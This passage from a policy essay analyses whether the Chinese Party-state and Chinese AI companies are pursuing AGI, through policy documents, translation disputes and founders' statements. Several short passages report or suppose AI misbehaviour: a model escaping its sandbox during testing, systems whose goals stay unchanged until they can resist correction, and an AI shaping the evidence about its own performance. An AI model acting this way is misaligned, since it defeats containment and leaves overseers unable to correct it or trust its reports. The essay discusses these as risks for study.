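This argument assumes the Party is confident that its AGI would stay loyal, since it would not knowingly build a system that would take away its power. In *Wuhan's AI Development*, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) think that state-funded Chinese researchers already have a method in mind for keeping AGI loyal. All three work at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that follows Chinese technology closely.

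Their example is an institute that Peking University opened in the inland city of Wuhan in November 2022. Its chief scientist, Zhu Songchun, was a professor at UCLA before he returned to China in 2020 and founded an institute for general AI in Beijing. He doubts that a model can become an AGI by reading text. He thinks it needs "embodiment", or learning by acting in the real world or a close simulation, and values that give it a reason to explore.

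The Wuhan institute has built what it calls a large-scale social simulator. It combines data about individuals, groups and public services into a three-dimensional model of a city, where software agents with their own values interact. Officials could test a policy's long-term effects on this virtual population before imposing it on the real one. Zhu described version 1.0 in October 2024 and said its uses included early warning and monitoring population flows. In March 2025 a colleague from his Beijing institute spoke of a virtual society with millions of members. Sixteen researchers at Tsinghua University published a similar testbed in February 2025 and used it to study social problems, including the spread of inflammatory messages.

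The developers expect the AI to become more intelligent as it learns from the city, until it becomes an AGI. According to Hannas and colleagues, the developers also give it the Party's values during development, to motivate it and to keep what it learns and says in line with the Party's needs. If this worked, the Party would have an AI that governs people, learns from governing them and stays loyal.

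There is reason to discount this, because most descriptions of the simulator come from its developers or local newspapers, and Hannas and colleagues cite no independent test of its predictions. The developers they quote also speak of "value-driven" AI and of agents with emotions and needs, which is not obviously the same as Party ideology.

Even the stated goal of an earlier project in the city, "autonomously controllable AGI", may be less ambitious than it sounds. In Chinese technology policy, the phrase translated as "autonomously controllable" (自主可控) usually describes technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers. The Chinese term for AGI is also ambiguous, so a Wuhan official could have read the whole slogan as "home-grown general-purpose AI", without thinking about how to keep an AI smarter than people obedient.

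The Party may gain more confidence from its experience with chatbots than from anything in Wuhan. Chinese rules require generated content to reflect "core socialist values". Researchers at Fudan University tested how well different models comply and found that ByteDance's Doubao-Pro gave the most ideologically correct answers. A minister who reads that result could easily conclude that engineers know how to make an AI loyal.

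Gardels (2026) draws a similar conclusion in *Why China Will Rule AI*. He writes that in China "human alignment" means ideological alignment with the Party, which will stop superintelligent machines from threatening its dominance, but he doesn't explain how. As evidence, he cites dangers listed in the September article by Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security. The ones he selects are mostly things that hostile people might do with AI, such as spreading political rumours, breaking into networks and stealing secrets. A government can be alert to those dangers without knowing what to do about an AI that acts on its own.

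### Habits that get in the way

The Party could want a loyal AGI and still be bad at building one. The essay on a "controlled intelligence explosion" argues that the biggest obstacles to Chinese success in AI are ones the Party created. Despite its title, the essay is about Xi's hope for a great technological leap and the Party's wish to manage the resulting disruption, and it doesn't describe any Chinese plan for self-improving AI.

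Data laws put national security ahead of the easy flow of information that developers need. Censorship burdens Chinese models at home and makes them harder to sell in liberal democracies. Officials prefer small, cautious changes, while Xi is asking them for large advances. The Strategist calls the Party's obsession with security a self-imposed straitjacket that it could loosen. Premier Li Qiang was already promising AI companies "a relaxed environment" in 2024.

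Censorship rules have constrained Chinese AI less than the essay warned, at least for chatbots, since Chinese laboratories have released strong models while complying with them. The rules may become a greater constraint as AI approaches AGI. A system that learns from everything in a city will learn things that the Party does not want it to know, including how people talk in private. If it reasons well, it may also draw its own conclusions about them. Its developers would then have to choose between making it more obedient and making it more capable, unless they found a way to do both.

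### One belief separates the two arguments

In both the instrument argument and the refusal argument, the Party puts its own rule first and would never knowingly hand power to a machine. The arguments differ on whether the Party thinks it can control what it builds. Evidence that Chinese leaders strongly want control therefore can't settle the dispute, because it fits both arguments.

The belief might also be false, which gives four cases:

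| | Control is possible | Control is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| **The Party thinks it can control AGI** | It builds AGI and strengthens its rule | It builds AGI and loses control |
| **The Party thinks it cannot** | It forbids AGI and gives up a useful tool | It forbids AGI and avoids a disaster of its own making |

Tegmark expects the Party to end up in the bottom right corner. People who fear a permanent Chinese dictatorship are thinking of the top left. In the top right, the Party builds AGI to strengthen its rule, as the instrument argument predicts, but AGI does not strengthen its rule.

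The Party could easily make this mistake. Tegmark complains that alignment work changes a model's outputs and not its goals, and the same complaint applies to censors, who judge a model by its answers. Each test a model passes makes officials trust it more, so they give it more to run. The methods might work well on weaker systems, which cannot do much harm whatever their aims, and the Party would take that as proof that the methods were sound. It would not discover that they had left a system's goals unchanged until the system was capable enough to resist correction.

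The Party's way of governing could make the mistake harder to notice. A laboratory director whose budget depends on success has little reason to report that his AI is behaving oddly, and the provincial official who sponsored him has even less. If the leadership also relied on the AI to watch society and summarise its findings, the AI would supply part of the evidence about its own performance. American companies also have reasons to believe good news, but an American engineer who thinks his company is fooling itself can resign and tell a newspaper.

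Even if Beijing were only partly fooled into believing that AGI would strengthen the Party's rule, fear of an American monopoly could lead it to gamble on building AGI. It will be willing to overlook more doubt as its fear of the American lead grows.

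## What Chinese policy documents say about AGI

The refusal and instrument arguments both depend on the Party's leaders having AGI in mind. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), appears in three of the six main national texts on AI since 2017, and none has more than a sentence on it.

| Date | Text | Contains the term? | Operative words |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | State Council, New Generation AI Development Plan | Once, in a list of research topics | "data-driven" models and theory |
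| October 2018 | Xi at a Politburo study session | No | "bravely venture into the uncharted zones" |
| April 2023 | Politburo readout | Yes | "development of artificial general intelligence" |
| April 2025 | Xi at a Politburo study session | No | "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" |
| August 2025 | State Council, "AI+" opinions | No | "a revolutionary leap in productive forces" |
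| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | Yes, in half a sentence | "explore development paths" |

The English translations of the 2018 and 2025 passages come from the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, an October 2025 study that calls AGI a top priority of the Party. Chan's *Does China care about AGI?* (2026) reviews much of the same material and concludes that Beijing isn't focused on AGI. The two studies differ partly over how to translate one phrase.

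### One term, two meanings

The Chinese word *tongyong* means "in common use" or "all-purpose". When it comes before the Chinese term for "artificial intelligence", the phrase can grammatically mean either AGI as people in San Francisco use the term or just AI with many uses, as opposed to a system that only recognises faces.

People in China use 通用人工智能 both for AGI and for AI that already exists. In April 2025 the state research institute CCID (中国电子信息产业发展研究院, 2025) published a report on the 通用人工智能 industry and measured it by the world market for large language models. That industry already exists, so the term can't mean AGI there. In *基于ChatGPT的通用人工智能发展情况及对广东的启示* ("General AI based on ChatGPT and its lessons for Guangdong"), Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) treated ChatGPT as an example of 通用人工智能 and advised their province on how to develop more of it.

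Other writers clearly mean AGI. An August 2026 article, *通用人工智能是发展AI的主要方向吗?* ("Is AGI the main direction for developing AI?"), discusses when AGI will arrive and whether today's machine learning can produce it at all, questions that would make little sense for a chatbot already on sale. It argues that AGI is not the main direction, because China needs "trustworthy and usable AI" more. The scholar Liu Yongmou complains that technical writers on AGI share no definition of the term.

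Chinese speakers can make clear that they mean AGI by using the English abbreviation, as DeepSeek's founder did when he called AGI his company's destination. The national policy documents do not use the abbreviation.

### From the 2017 plan to the Politburo's first mention

In the 2017 plan, the phrase appears in a box of basic research topics. Jamestown translates it as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" and concludes that AGI was a research target from the start. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) has "data-driven common AI data models and theories" and uses "common" again a few lines later for swarm computing methods. CSET agrees with Jamestown and says the plan announced China's intent to build AGI.

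Other parts of the plan give better evidence of ambition. The State Council wanted research on systems combining people and machines, in which learning and reflection would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". The plan's dated goals cover research, industry and regulation. By 2030 China was to achieve major breakthroughs in fields such as brain-inspired and autonomous intelligence, and to have a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. But none of the dated goals mentions AGI, so officials could meet them all without building it. According to ChinaTalk, the "AI megaproject" of those years cost about $300 million and ended up paying for dozens of small research projects.

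CSET also examined Chinese papers published after the plan, from 2018 to 2022. It found that most dealt with routine applications, but that a significant body of work concerned technologies that could lead to AGI. So some Chinese researchers were serious about AGI, though the papers don't show whether the plan's drafters had asked them to be.

In October 2018 Xi told the Politburo that AI was a strategic lever in global technological competition. He urged scientists into the field's 无人区 ("no man's land") and asked for disruptive breakthroughs in theory and tools. Jamestown calls the speech a blueprint that presupposed AGI ambitions, even though Xi never used the term. That reading relies heavily on a stock metaphor. Bai Chunli, a former president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, used it in a 2023 speech to describe gaps in basic theory and key technologies, as reported in Huanqiu's *中科院原院长白春礼:2030年我国人工智能核心产业规模将超过1万亿元*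 (2023). Xi clearly wanted more than better cameras, but the breakthroughs he asked for could fall well short of AGI.

The Politburo first used the term 通用人工智能 (AGI) in April 2023, when it stressed the need to develop the technology and build an "innovation ecosystem" around it. The members may have meant machines as capable as people, or they may have wanted a Chinese equivalent of ChatGPT, which had been released five months earlier.

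### How the *People's Daily* explained the phrase

A meeting readout gives officials little more than a slogan, so Party newspapers help explain what officials are expected to do. A couple of months after the April meeting, the *People's Daily* ran an opinion article, 重视通用人工智能发展 ("Focusing on General AI Development"), that referred directly to the meeting.

The writer contrasted general AI with specialised AI, which performs one task with one set of algorithms. General AI, by this definition, processes text, images and speech together and handles new tasks by drawing on similar tasks and existing knowledge. The writer added that it was still at an early stage.

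A provincial official reading this would think of large models that handle several kinds of data, and would probably conclude that his province should support some. The text gives no date for a breakthrough and doesn't mention machines taking over research. The phrase had become advice to support a young and versatile technology, rather than the announcement of a race to AGI that it might have been.

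In ChinaTalk's staged debate, the Skeptic takes this as proof that the Politburo didn't mean AI that could outthink people. But the passage that Chan quotes from the same article says that general AI is "also known as strong AI" and can draw inferences as people do. "Strong AI" is an old name for something close to AGI. Gao Wen, who once briefed Xi on AI, used the term in the same newspaper in February 2025, when he described a transition "from weak AI to strong AI". The 2023 article made the goal sound less urgent, but it didn't rule out human-level AI. It also carried less authority than the readout it explained, so it can't settle what the Politburo meant.

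### Xi's second session and the AI+ plan

Xi held another Politburo session on AI in April 2025, about three months after DeepSeek's success. He called for advances in basic theory and for software and hardware that did not depend on foreigners. He did not mention AGI. Jamestown sees a tacit endorsement of AGI as attainable, and the timing makes that reading possible. But the Politburo had used the term two years earlier, so Xi could have used it in a session devoted to AI.

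The AI+ campaign began in 2024 as a successor to "Internet+", a drive launched in 2015 to get every industry online. In July 2025 Singer and Sheehan still described it as a "policy meme", a rallying cry that didn't assign duties to any ministry. The State Council's opinions of August 2025 set adoption targets of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, and a further milestone for 2035. The opinions cover science, industry, consumption, governance and international cooperation. They call for companies to become "AI-native", scientists to get their own foundation models, and public administration to adopt software agents. Chan observes that Chinese policy sets dates for the spread of AI but never for its capabilities.

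Jamestown argues that the opinions made "applied AGI" a national benchmark, but the passages it quotes don't contain the term. It makes a similar leap, the weakest step in its study, when it takes a meeting the industry ministry held in June 2025 as a sign that AGI had entered the core of industrial strategy. Officials at the meeting told their subordinates to coordinate "general large models and industry-specific large models". "General" is contrasted with "industry-specific" here, so it can only mean general-purpose.

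Sceptics tend to understate how radical the AI+ opinions are. The State Council expects AI to bring "deep changes to relations of production". In Marxist theory, the relations of production include who owns the factories and who works for whom, so the council is predicting a change in the social order. The leadership apparently expects the use of AI everywhere to bring that change, even without a machine that matches people at everything. Chan compares Beijing's view of AI to the usual view of electricity, which also changed a great deal although no one won a race to it.

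### Half a sentence in the Five-Year Plan

China's legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan on March 12, 2026. The plan mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the 2021 plan, according to Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute in DigiChina's forum on the plan. A forum post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, quotes the clause on AGI: 探索通用人工智能发展路径, "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The clause ends a sentence that encourages innovation in agents, robots and swarms.

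Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. That is right only if the phrase in the 2017 plan meant something other than AGI.

"Explore" is a cautious verb, because officials told to explore something must try but needn't succeed. The writer Johanna Costigan points out in the DigiChina forum that AGI appears in the five-year plan but not in the government's work report for 2026, which sets out tasks for the year. She infers that AGI is a longer-term goal.

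Costigan also thinks "general-purpose AI" is the better translation, and these two claims are hard to reconcile. Chinese companies were already selling general-purpose chatbots in March 2026, so it would be strange to treat general-purpose AI as a distant goal and look for a path to it. But the Chinese clause has no word for "toward", so it could just mean that somebody should study how general-purpose AI ought to develop.

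AGI in a loose sense seems the more natural reading, because the drafters put it after agents and robots, as if it were a further step. In May 2023, the city of Beijing promised to explore "new paths" to 通用人工智能 (探索通用人工智能新路径) through robots and brain-inspired systems, and nearly the same words appeared in the national plan three years later.

The forum poster thought that giving AGI half a sentence in a 140-page document showed that the drafters didn't understand what it would mean. Someone pointed out in reply that five-year plans usually feed into the promotion criteria for provincial leaders, so this clause may direct more money than the 2017 plan did. The five-year plan also promises "extraordinary measures", but according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), that promise covers AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields together.

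In his keynote to the World AI Conference in summer 2026, Xi again emphasised open source and AI as a public good, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026).

### Two readings of the same record

ChinaTalk published a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic and sided with the Skeptic. It found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon, and no central project to build it. The Skeptic's case was strongest on what officials did after announcing something. The Believer cites the Bank of China's promise of 1 trillion yuan for AI over five years, made at an event attended by the economic planners and most of the big technology companies. The Skeptic points out that the money is for chips and data, but also for robotics, new materials and small aircraft. The Believer also cites DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's meeting with Premier Li Qiang about the 2025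 work report. The report then called for wide use of large models and for phones and computers with AI in them, so if Liang had argued for AGI, he got little of what he wanted.

The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (September 2025) took the Skeptic's side. Jamestown's reply, published a month later, argues that commentators have set up a false choice between advancing the frontier and diffusion, the spread of existing AI through the economy. In Jamestown's account, the Party wants both, and each helps the other. Diffusion brings growth and legitimacy, and frontier research gives China control over the technology it is spreading. A list of everyday applications therefore doesn't show that Beijing is indifferent to AGI.

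Jamestown is right that a government can put AI in hospitals and fund AGI research in the same year, which is a good objection to a careless version of the sceptical case. But Jamestown's own claim is very hard to test. If support for applications counts as part of the pursuit of AGI, almost any AI policy confirms the claim. Sceptics can make the same mistake in reverse by translating every inconvenient use of 通用人工智能 as "general-purpose AI".

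### Three disputed items

After the Politburo's statement of 2023, the industry ministry made 通用人工智能 a focus of a new funding round. The projects were to set up data centres with 1,024 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips used to train models) by 2025. ChinaTalk's Skeptic calls this a rounding error, since American developers were building clusters of 100,000. He is also amused that the ministry listed AGI alongside the Metaverse.

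Jamestown's study leaves out these projects, which make most sense if the ministry understood the Politburo to mean large models in general. Someone who shared the study's view could call them early pilots, since ministries often respond to a slogan with whatever money they have. But the projects amount to about 1% of an American cluster, which is weak evidence of a top priority.

The city of Beijing issued its measures in May 2023, within a month of the Politburo meeting. It promised shared computing power, open training data and platforms for evaluating AGI, along with the "new paths". Anhui province wrote a three-year action plan for general AI and held a national competition with more than 300 teams, some of which could win large subsidies if they moved to the province. Inner Mongolia also held a contest. In April 2025, Shanghai issued a notice that divided general AI into embodied, scientific,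 spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence.

According to Jamestown, the central government sets a direction and the provinces test ways to get there. Jamestown calls the Beijing municipal government's measures the first systematic local policy to treat AGI as achievable. ChinaTalk's Skeptic says the details of the policies are about healthcare, urban management and self-driving cars. Chan says that "AI" and "AGI" are almost interchangeable in these documents.

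Chan seems right about most of them. Local officials put the central government's current slogan on things they wanted anyway, as they later did with AI+, and a contest for the best *application* of general AI rewards products. The exception is the city of Beijing, which funded brain-inspired alternatives to chatbots and had no reason to do so if it only wanted chatbots.

Zhu Songchun, whose simulated city in Wuhan came up earlier, founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) in 2020. The Beijing city government and two national ministries backed it, and Peking and Tsinghua universities are partners. Its task is to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of a human. The institute says it set up a national key laboratory with Peking University in 2023 and in 2024 unveiled Tong Tong, a simulated little girl it calls the world's first general intelligent agent.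 The city government mentioned Tong Tong in its annual work report.

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) can't be dismissed as a translation problem. Zhu, its director, means AGI, and the state began funding the institute two years before ChatGPT. Jamestown describes BIGAI as the flagship of a national effort. Chan, who also discusses similar institutes in Chongqing and Hefei, reads it differently, arguing that a government hiding an AGI programme would be unlikely to name an institute after it. BIGAI doesn't come up in ChinaTalk's debate.

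BIGAI is the best evidence that Chinese officials will fund AGI as a scientific goal. It is much weaker evidence that AGI is central to their plans, because the state funds many projects that are unlikely to succeed, and BIGAI is a single institute pursuing one professor's theory.

### What a national project would look like

China has run crash programmes before. The model is "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era effort that produced nuclear weapons and a satellite, which Xi often invokes. A crash programme for AGI would differ from ordinary AI policy in its budget, organisation and secrecy.

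An AGI budget would be a large sum set aside for AGI alone, much of it spent on a few very big computing clusters. Nobody has identified such a budget. The Bank of China's trillion yuan is spread across the whole AI industry, and the $47 billion third round of the state's chip fund would make sense for economic or military reasons even without any interest in AGI. The Five-Year Plan does propose to "explore" ultra-large computing clusters, which deserves watching. But Kendra Schaefer of Trivium says that on computing power, the plan focuses mainly on reducing waste. The national network it describes would send work to half-idle data centres.

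In a project of this kind, one body would have the authority to take chips and researchers from companies. In February 2026, Chan saw no sign that Beijing was taking over the data centres of Alibaba or Tencent. If anything, the Five-Year Plan gives leading companies more freedom to choose their technical routes, even on state-funded projects, as Ben Murphy of CSET notes.

The evidence on secrecy is more mixed. Besides the reported screening of DeepSeek's investors and the surrendered passports, Singer and Sheehan describe officials telling headhunters to leave the company's staff alone, and directives for leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. A government would do these things if it were starting a secret project, but also if it had just discovered that it had a national champion. Chan's test is whether laboratories stop publishing their best models. In the summer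 of 2026, laboratory leaders told Asia Society that the government had not pressed them to withhold anything from publication, although there were public reports that Beijing was considering limits on the export of advanced models.

Chan also argues that a government trying to build AGI as quickly as possible would have rushed to buy every advanced Nvidia chip it could get, while Beijing has rationed them to protect Chinese chipmakers. But all of his tests are designed to detect a rapid push for AGI. A leadership that expected AGI in 2040 might well develop domestic chips first and let its companies publish in the meantime.

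ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes a common Chinese expectation that AGI will come from machines that act in the physical world and learn from the results. A programme based on that idea would look like robotics policy, so an American looking for an AGI programme might miss it among China's many robotics policies.

By late September 2026 there was still no public record of a national AGI project in China. Thompson reported growing doubts that month that China was indifferent to AGI, but these came from news about companies and researchers, such as a leaked transcript of a DeepSeek investor meeting. The largest gap in the public record is the armed forces. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence in 2025 of a top-down Chinese push for AGI, but acknowledged that he could not see into the defence sector.

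## What Chinese AI companies are trying to build

The clearest statements that anyone in China is trying to build AGI come from company heads. In May 2023 Liang Wenfeng, whose hedge fund High-Flyer had just set up DeepSeek, told an interviewer, "We're going to do AGI". In the same interview, published by 暗涌Waves as *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), he said that large language models were probably a necessary step. He had no product to advertise at the time, because DeepSeek had not yet released a model.

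Other founders talk the same way. The quotations from early 2025 in this table come from ChinaTalk's staged debate, which doesn't date each one.

| Company | Who | When | Words | Speaks of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, founder | May 2023, repeated in 2026 | "We're going to do AGI" | AGI |
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin, chief executive | By early 2025 | "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years" | AGI |
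| Z.ai (Zhipu in China) | Tang Jie, founder | By early 2025 | research "around superintelligence and superalignment" | AGI and superintelligence |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie, chief executive | By early 2025 | compares the road to AGI to the Long March | AGI |
| Alibaba | Eddie Wu, chief executive | Early 2025 | "Alibaba's ultimate goal is to achieve AGI" | AGI, later superintelligence |
| Tencent | Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist | June 2026 | "AI is a long-term game" | Neither, in these remarks |
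| Baidu | Robin Li, chief executive | By early 2025 | "today's most powerful AI is far from AGI" | Doubts that AGI is near |
| Huawei | Eric Xu, rotating chairman | Autumn 2026 | developers "may need to speed up their pace" | Neither, in these remarks |

Some of this is salesmanship. Qian, in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that jokes about being full of bubbles. She advises anyone asking how seriously China takes AGI to first say what they mean by AGI and whom they mean by China. Eddie Wu, for example, said AGI would be able to do more than 80% of what people can do and, since wages make up half of the world's GDP, would create the world's largest industry. He was describing a business opportunity, and a machine that only just passed 80% would fall short of AGI in the usual sense. At Alibaba's Apsara conference in September 2025, he went further and called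 superintelligence the ultimate goal and AGI only the start. Alibaba rents out computing power, so he had a commercial reason to predict high demand for it.

Robin Li is less skeptical than he sounds. He said that nobody knows yet how to reach that level of intelligence, and Liang would agree. The two men differ mainly in how they respond to not knowing.

Tencent's Yao is harder to classify. He worked at OpenAI before he joined Tencent in December 2025, so he knows how people in San Francisco talk about AGI. But the theme of his public conversation in June 2026, Sinica's *In the Second Half of Tencent’s AI Journey* (2026), was that AI's value has to be shown in actual use. According to Zheng and Liao, in *Tencent Pushes Back on AI Lag Criticism, Calling AI a ‘Long-Term Game’*, the company was responding to complaints that it had been slow, and a company that is behind would naturally describe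 AI as a long-term effort.

### Four hours with DeepSeek's investors

DeepSeek is the best case for testing whether a founder means what he says. In 2026 its founder, Liang, spoke to investors for four hours in a closed meeting, which Thompson dates to May. Minutes of the meeting spread online in July, and ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* analyses them in detail.

Liang told the investors that the vast majority of DeepSeek's resources would go into finding the upper limits of machine intelligence. He has so little interest in consumers that the company once considered closing its consumer products. Once AGI exists, he said, making products will be trivial. He considers learning the most important problem. Today's models depend on people feeding them carefully prepared data, and he wants models that keep learning on their own. He admitted that his team doesn't know how to do this.

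The leaked minutes may be unreliable, but other reporting supports their main point. A source told the South China Morning Post that Liang had repeatedly stressed AGI to investors in an online meeting. Fortune (2026) cites Bloomberg's reporting that DeepSeek's managers put groundbreaking research ahead of short-term profit. Liang also put about 20 billion yuan of his own money into the funding round, nearly half of the total, which suggests he is serious about AGI.

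According to the minutes, Liang expects AI research to become "self-iterating" first, and the resulting systems then to work out how to run robots. He called "world models", which learn to predict how physical surroundings behave, irrelevant to reaching higher intelligence. His view is an exception to a common generalisation about Chinese researchers. Qian writes in her ChinaTalk essay on self-improvement that they tend to expect AGI to come slowly, through robots, while Americans expect a sudden explosion in software. She may well be right about most Chinese scientists, but not about Liang, who founded the country's best-known laboratory.

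Liang does not seem to think he needs to hurry, though. His researchers rarely work overtime and spend about half their time on projects they choose themselves. Even so, Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* reported in June that DeepSeek hoped to at least double the size of every department.

### Self-improvement comes into the open

In 2026 Chinese AI labs began to talk openly about recursive self-improvement, and Z.ai has gone furthest. The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan* describes a programme from Tang Jie that includes "digital employees", AI agents that review each other's code and divide up resources, and "fully self training", in which AI systems produce new knowledge through self-play. In self-play, a system learns by playing against copies of itself, which is how game programs learned to beat champions. It works best where a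 computer can check the result, which is easier in programming or mathematics than in most other work.

On September 13 the company said that about 60% of the net proceeds from a US$5 billion fundraising would go to its next models and its "fully self-training system", according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. The announcement doesn't break down that 60%, so the share for self-training is unclear. Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that by November Tang was calling recursive self-improvement a critical pathway to AGI and warning that it would create new risks for human oversight.

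Four days after Z.ai's announcement, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and elsewhere published *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a paper that describes five stages of AI self-improvement. At first, an AI carries out improvement procedures that human engineers designed. Next, it chooses how to upgrade itself. Later, it works out what new information or experience it needs, and adapts after release. In the final stage, it keeps refining the methods by which it improves. A chatbot correcting one of its answers doesn't count under the paper's definition, because an improvement has to outlast the task and pass to the system's successors.

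MiniMax has described what sounds like one of the early stages. Its researchers wrote that their 2.7 model could update its memory and build skills while running training experiments, and that this experience fed back into the model's own learning.

None of this shows that a Chinese laboratory has a system near the final stage. The five-stage paper gives no timetable and predicts that progress will be much easier in software than in robotics or scientific discovery. In TMTPost's *RSI概念过热，一线学者：有炒作成分* ("The RSI concept is overheating"), published eleven days later, a working researcher called the talk partly hype. That seems a fair warning about companies that are raising money. But Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, who called himself an outlier, told Thompson that Chinese firms take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe, citing earnings calls as well as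 founders' speeches.

### AGI without superintelligence

The blogger jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they expect machines that match people but not machines that far surpass them. This can't be true of every company, since Tang and Wu have both used the word superintelligence. It does fit Liang, who talks about AGI constantly but didn't mention its dangers, at least in that meeting.

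Whether people expect AI to stop near the human level affects which risks seem real to them. Those who do will worry about unemployment, hackers and careless agents, all of which governments know how to think about, while those who expect AI to keep improving will worry that nobody could correct it once it passes that level.

It is difficult to hold this belief and also pursue recursive self-improvement, because a system that can improve the methods by which it improves has no obvious reason to stop at the level of a good engineer. It might stop there if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if a shortage of chips limits how many experiments it can run. The founders may also have something more modest in mind. Yao at Tencent calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", which is a fair description if it only means using today's model to help build tomorrow's. Laboratories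 could start with that version and move towards the more dramatic one through small steps that each look sensible, without ever deciding to attempt it.

### Safety as something to borrow

Chorzempa says that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers in safety too. They think the Americans are dealing with the hard problems of alignment and security, and that they can use the results. This approach would save money, but it depends on the Americans succeeding and publishing what they learn. American methods also might not work if a Chinese laboratory builds AGI differently, for example with Liang's continuously learning models.

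Eric Xu of Huawei went further, wondering whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the "type of risk" that American companies were debating. He said Chinese developers might have to speed up so that they could "also feel the risks". Catherine Thorbecke quotes the remark from Reuters in her Korea Times column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, and adds that Xu acknowledged the need for balance. She treats the remark as a sign of how unhelpful the debate has become.

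Xu is partly right. Engineers learn about failures from systems that fail, and a weak model can't escape containment. But he would have companies move closer to the danger to be convinced it is real, which is a poor plan if they can't reverse the first serious failure. Some evidence is also already available. Thorbecke reports that during cybersecurity testing, Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. The account comes from Frontier Security, an American firm.

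In a recent paper, DeepSeek researchers including Liang, the company's founder, warn that the behaviour of agents can be "untrustworthy". The word could mean that agents make careless mistakes or that they deceive users, and careless mistakes are enough to worry a company selling software. In August 2026 DeepSeek developed a "harness" that gives its models more freedom to run code and use outside software. Like American laboratories, the company is making its systems more independent even though its founder has described them as hard to trust.

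Chinese and American AI companies have made formal safety promises that are more alike than the two countries' reputations suggest. Z.ai was the only Chinese company among the original sixteen signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The signatories promised to define the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those levels. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed separate commitments through an industry alliance. They promised safety teams, testing and more transparency, but did not specify a level of risk at which they would stop.

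The leading American laboratories have turned promises like Seoul's into published frameworks, which say what dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model shows them. Tang's programme at Z.ai has the same basic idea, with safeguards that grow along with a model's abilities. The five-stage paper calls for verified testing environments before any self-made update goes into use. Both proposals are closer to statements of principle than to procedures. Procedures don't prevent every failure, though. OpenAI had a framework in place when the break-in at Hugging Face happened in July 2026.

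The two sides also differ in what they tell investors. Anthropic raised existential dangers in the prospectus for its public offering, according to Thorbecke, while Liang did not mention them in his four-hour talk. Part of the difference is legal, because a prospectus, unlike a founder's talk, has to list risks. But Liang had time to raise the subject, since he covered topics ranging from Huawei's chips to his staff's working hours.

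### What the state can stop, and what it can see

The Party has several ways to control these companies. Its constitution requires any workplace with three or more Party members to form a branch, including at private companies, and company law requires firms to accommodate the branch's meetings. A branch can relay the Party's instructions to the company and report information back. But its members are employees, and Party membership doesn't qualify them to judge how close a model is to AGI.

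State investment gives officials another source of influence over AI companies. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, one of Beijing's main ways of investing in the sector, was among DeepSeek's backers in 2026, and Z.ai took money from several state-led funds in March 2025. The state gained less influence over DeepSeek than it might have, because Liang led the round himself. People had expected the government's chip fund to lead it. Liang told investors that the government "won't give [them] a cent" if the company fails. ChinaTalk warns against taking this literally, because the Party can coerce a small laboratory even without funding it.

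Officials can also delay a product. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot Ernie in March 2023, then waited months for a licence to offer it to the public. Officials can stop people from leaving the country too, as the travel directives and surrendered passports at DeepSeek showed.

Approval from China's top leaders offers companies little protection. Liang met both Li Qiang and Xi within weeks of DeepSeek's success, but the Skeptic in the ChinaTalk debate recalls that an earlier premier, Li Keqiang, courted Jack Ma in 2013, years before the crackdown reached Alibaba. The Skeptic also notes that the most prestigious seats at the meeting with Xi went to hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD.

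These powers are much more useful for stopping a company than for finding out what it has. Licensing covers finished products offered to the public and exempts research inside the company. An investor mostly learns what the founder chooses to say. Police who confiscate a researcher's passport know where he is but don't learn what he has discovered.

### Could a laboratory get there first?

Officials in Beijing must know that Liang wants to build AGI, since The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* is based on a report by Yicai, a state-owned outlet. If a laboratory surprised the leadership, the surprise would be about when AGI arrived. Officials who have heard founders promise AGI for years, and have seen the word on the front of a bar, might reasonably discount the next announcement.

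How likely this is depends on speed. If AGI arrives through a series of better models, each released and licensed, officials will have years to watch the economy change and ask questions. If it arrives through a self-training system, the most important changes could happen inside one company between two releases, and even the company might not understand them right away. Its demand for chips would give some warning, since a very large cluster is hard to hide, but chip purchases are not fully recorded. According to the leaked minutes, Liang said DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips" besides the 16,000 that Huawei had allocated to it.

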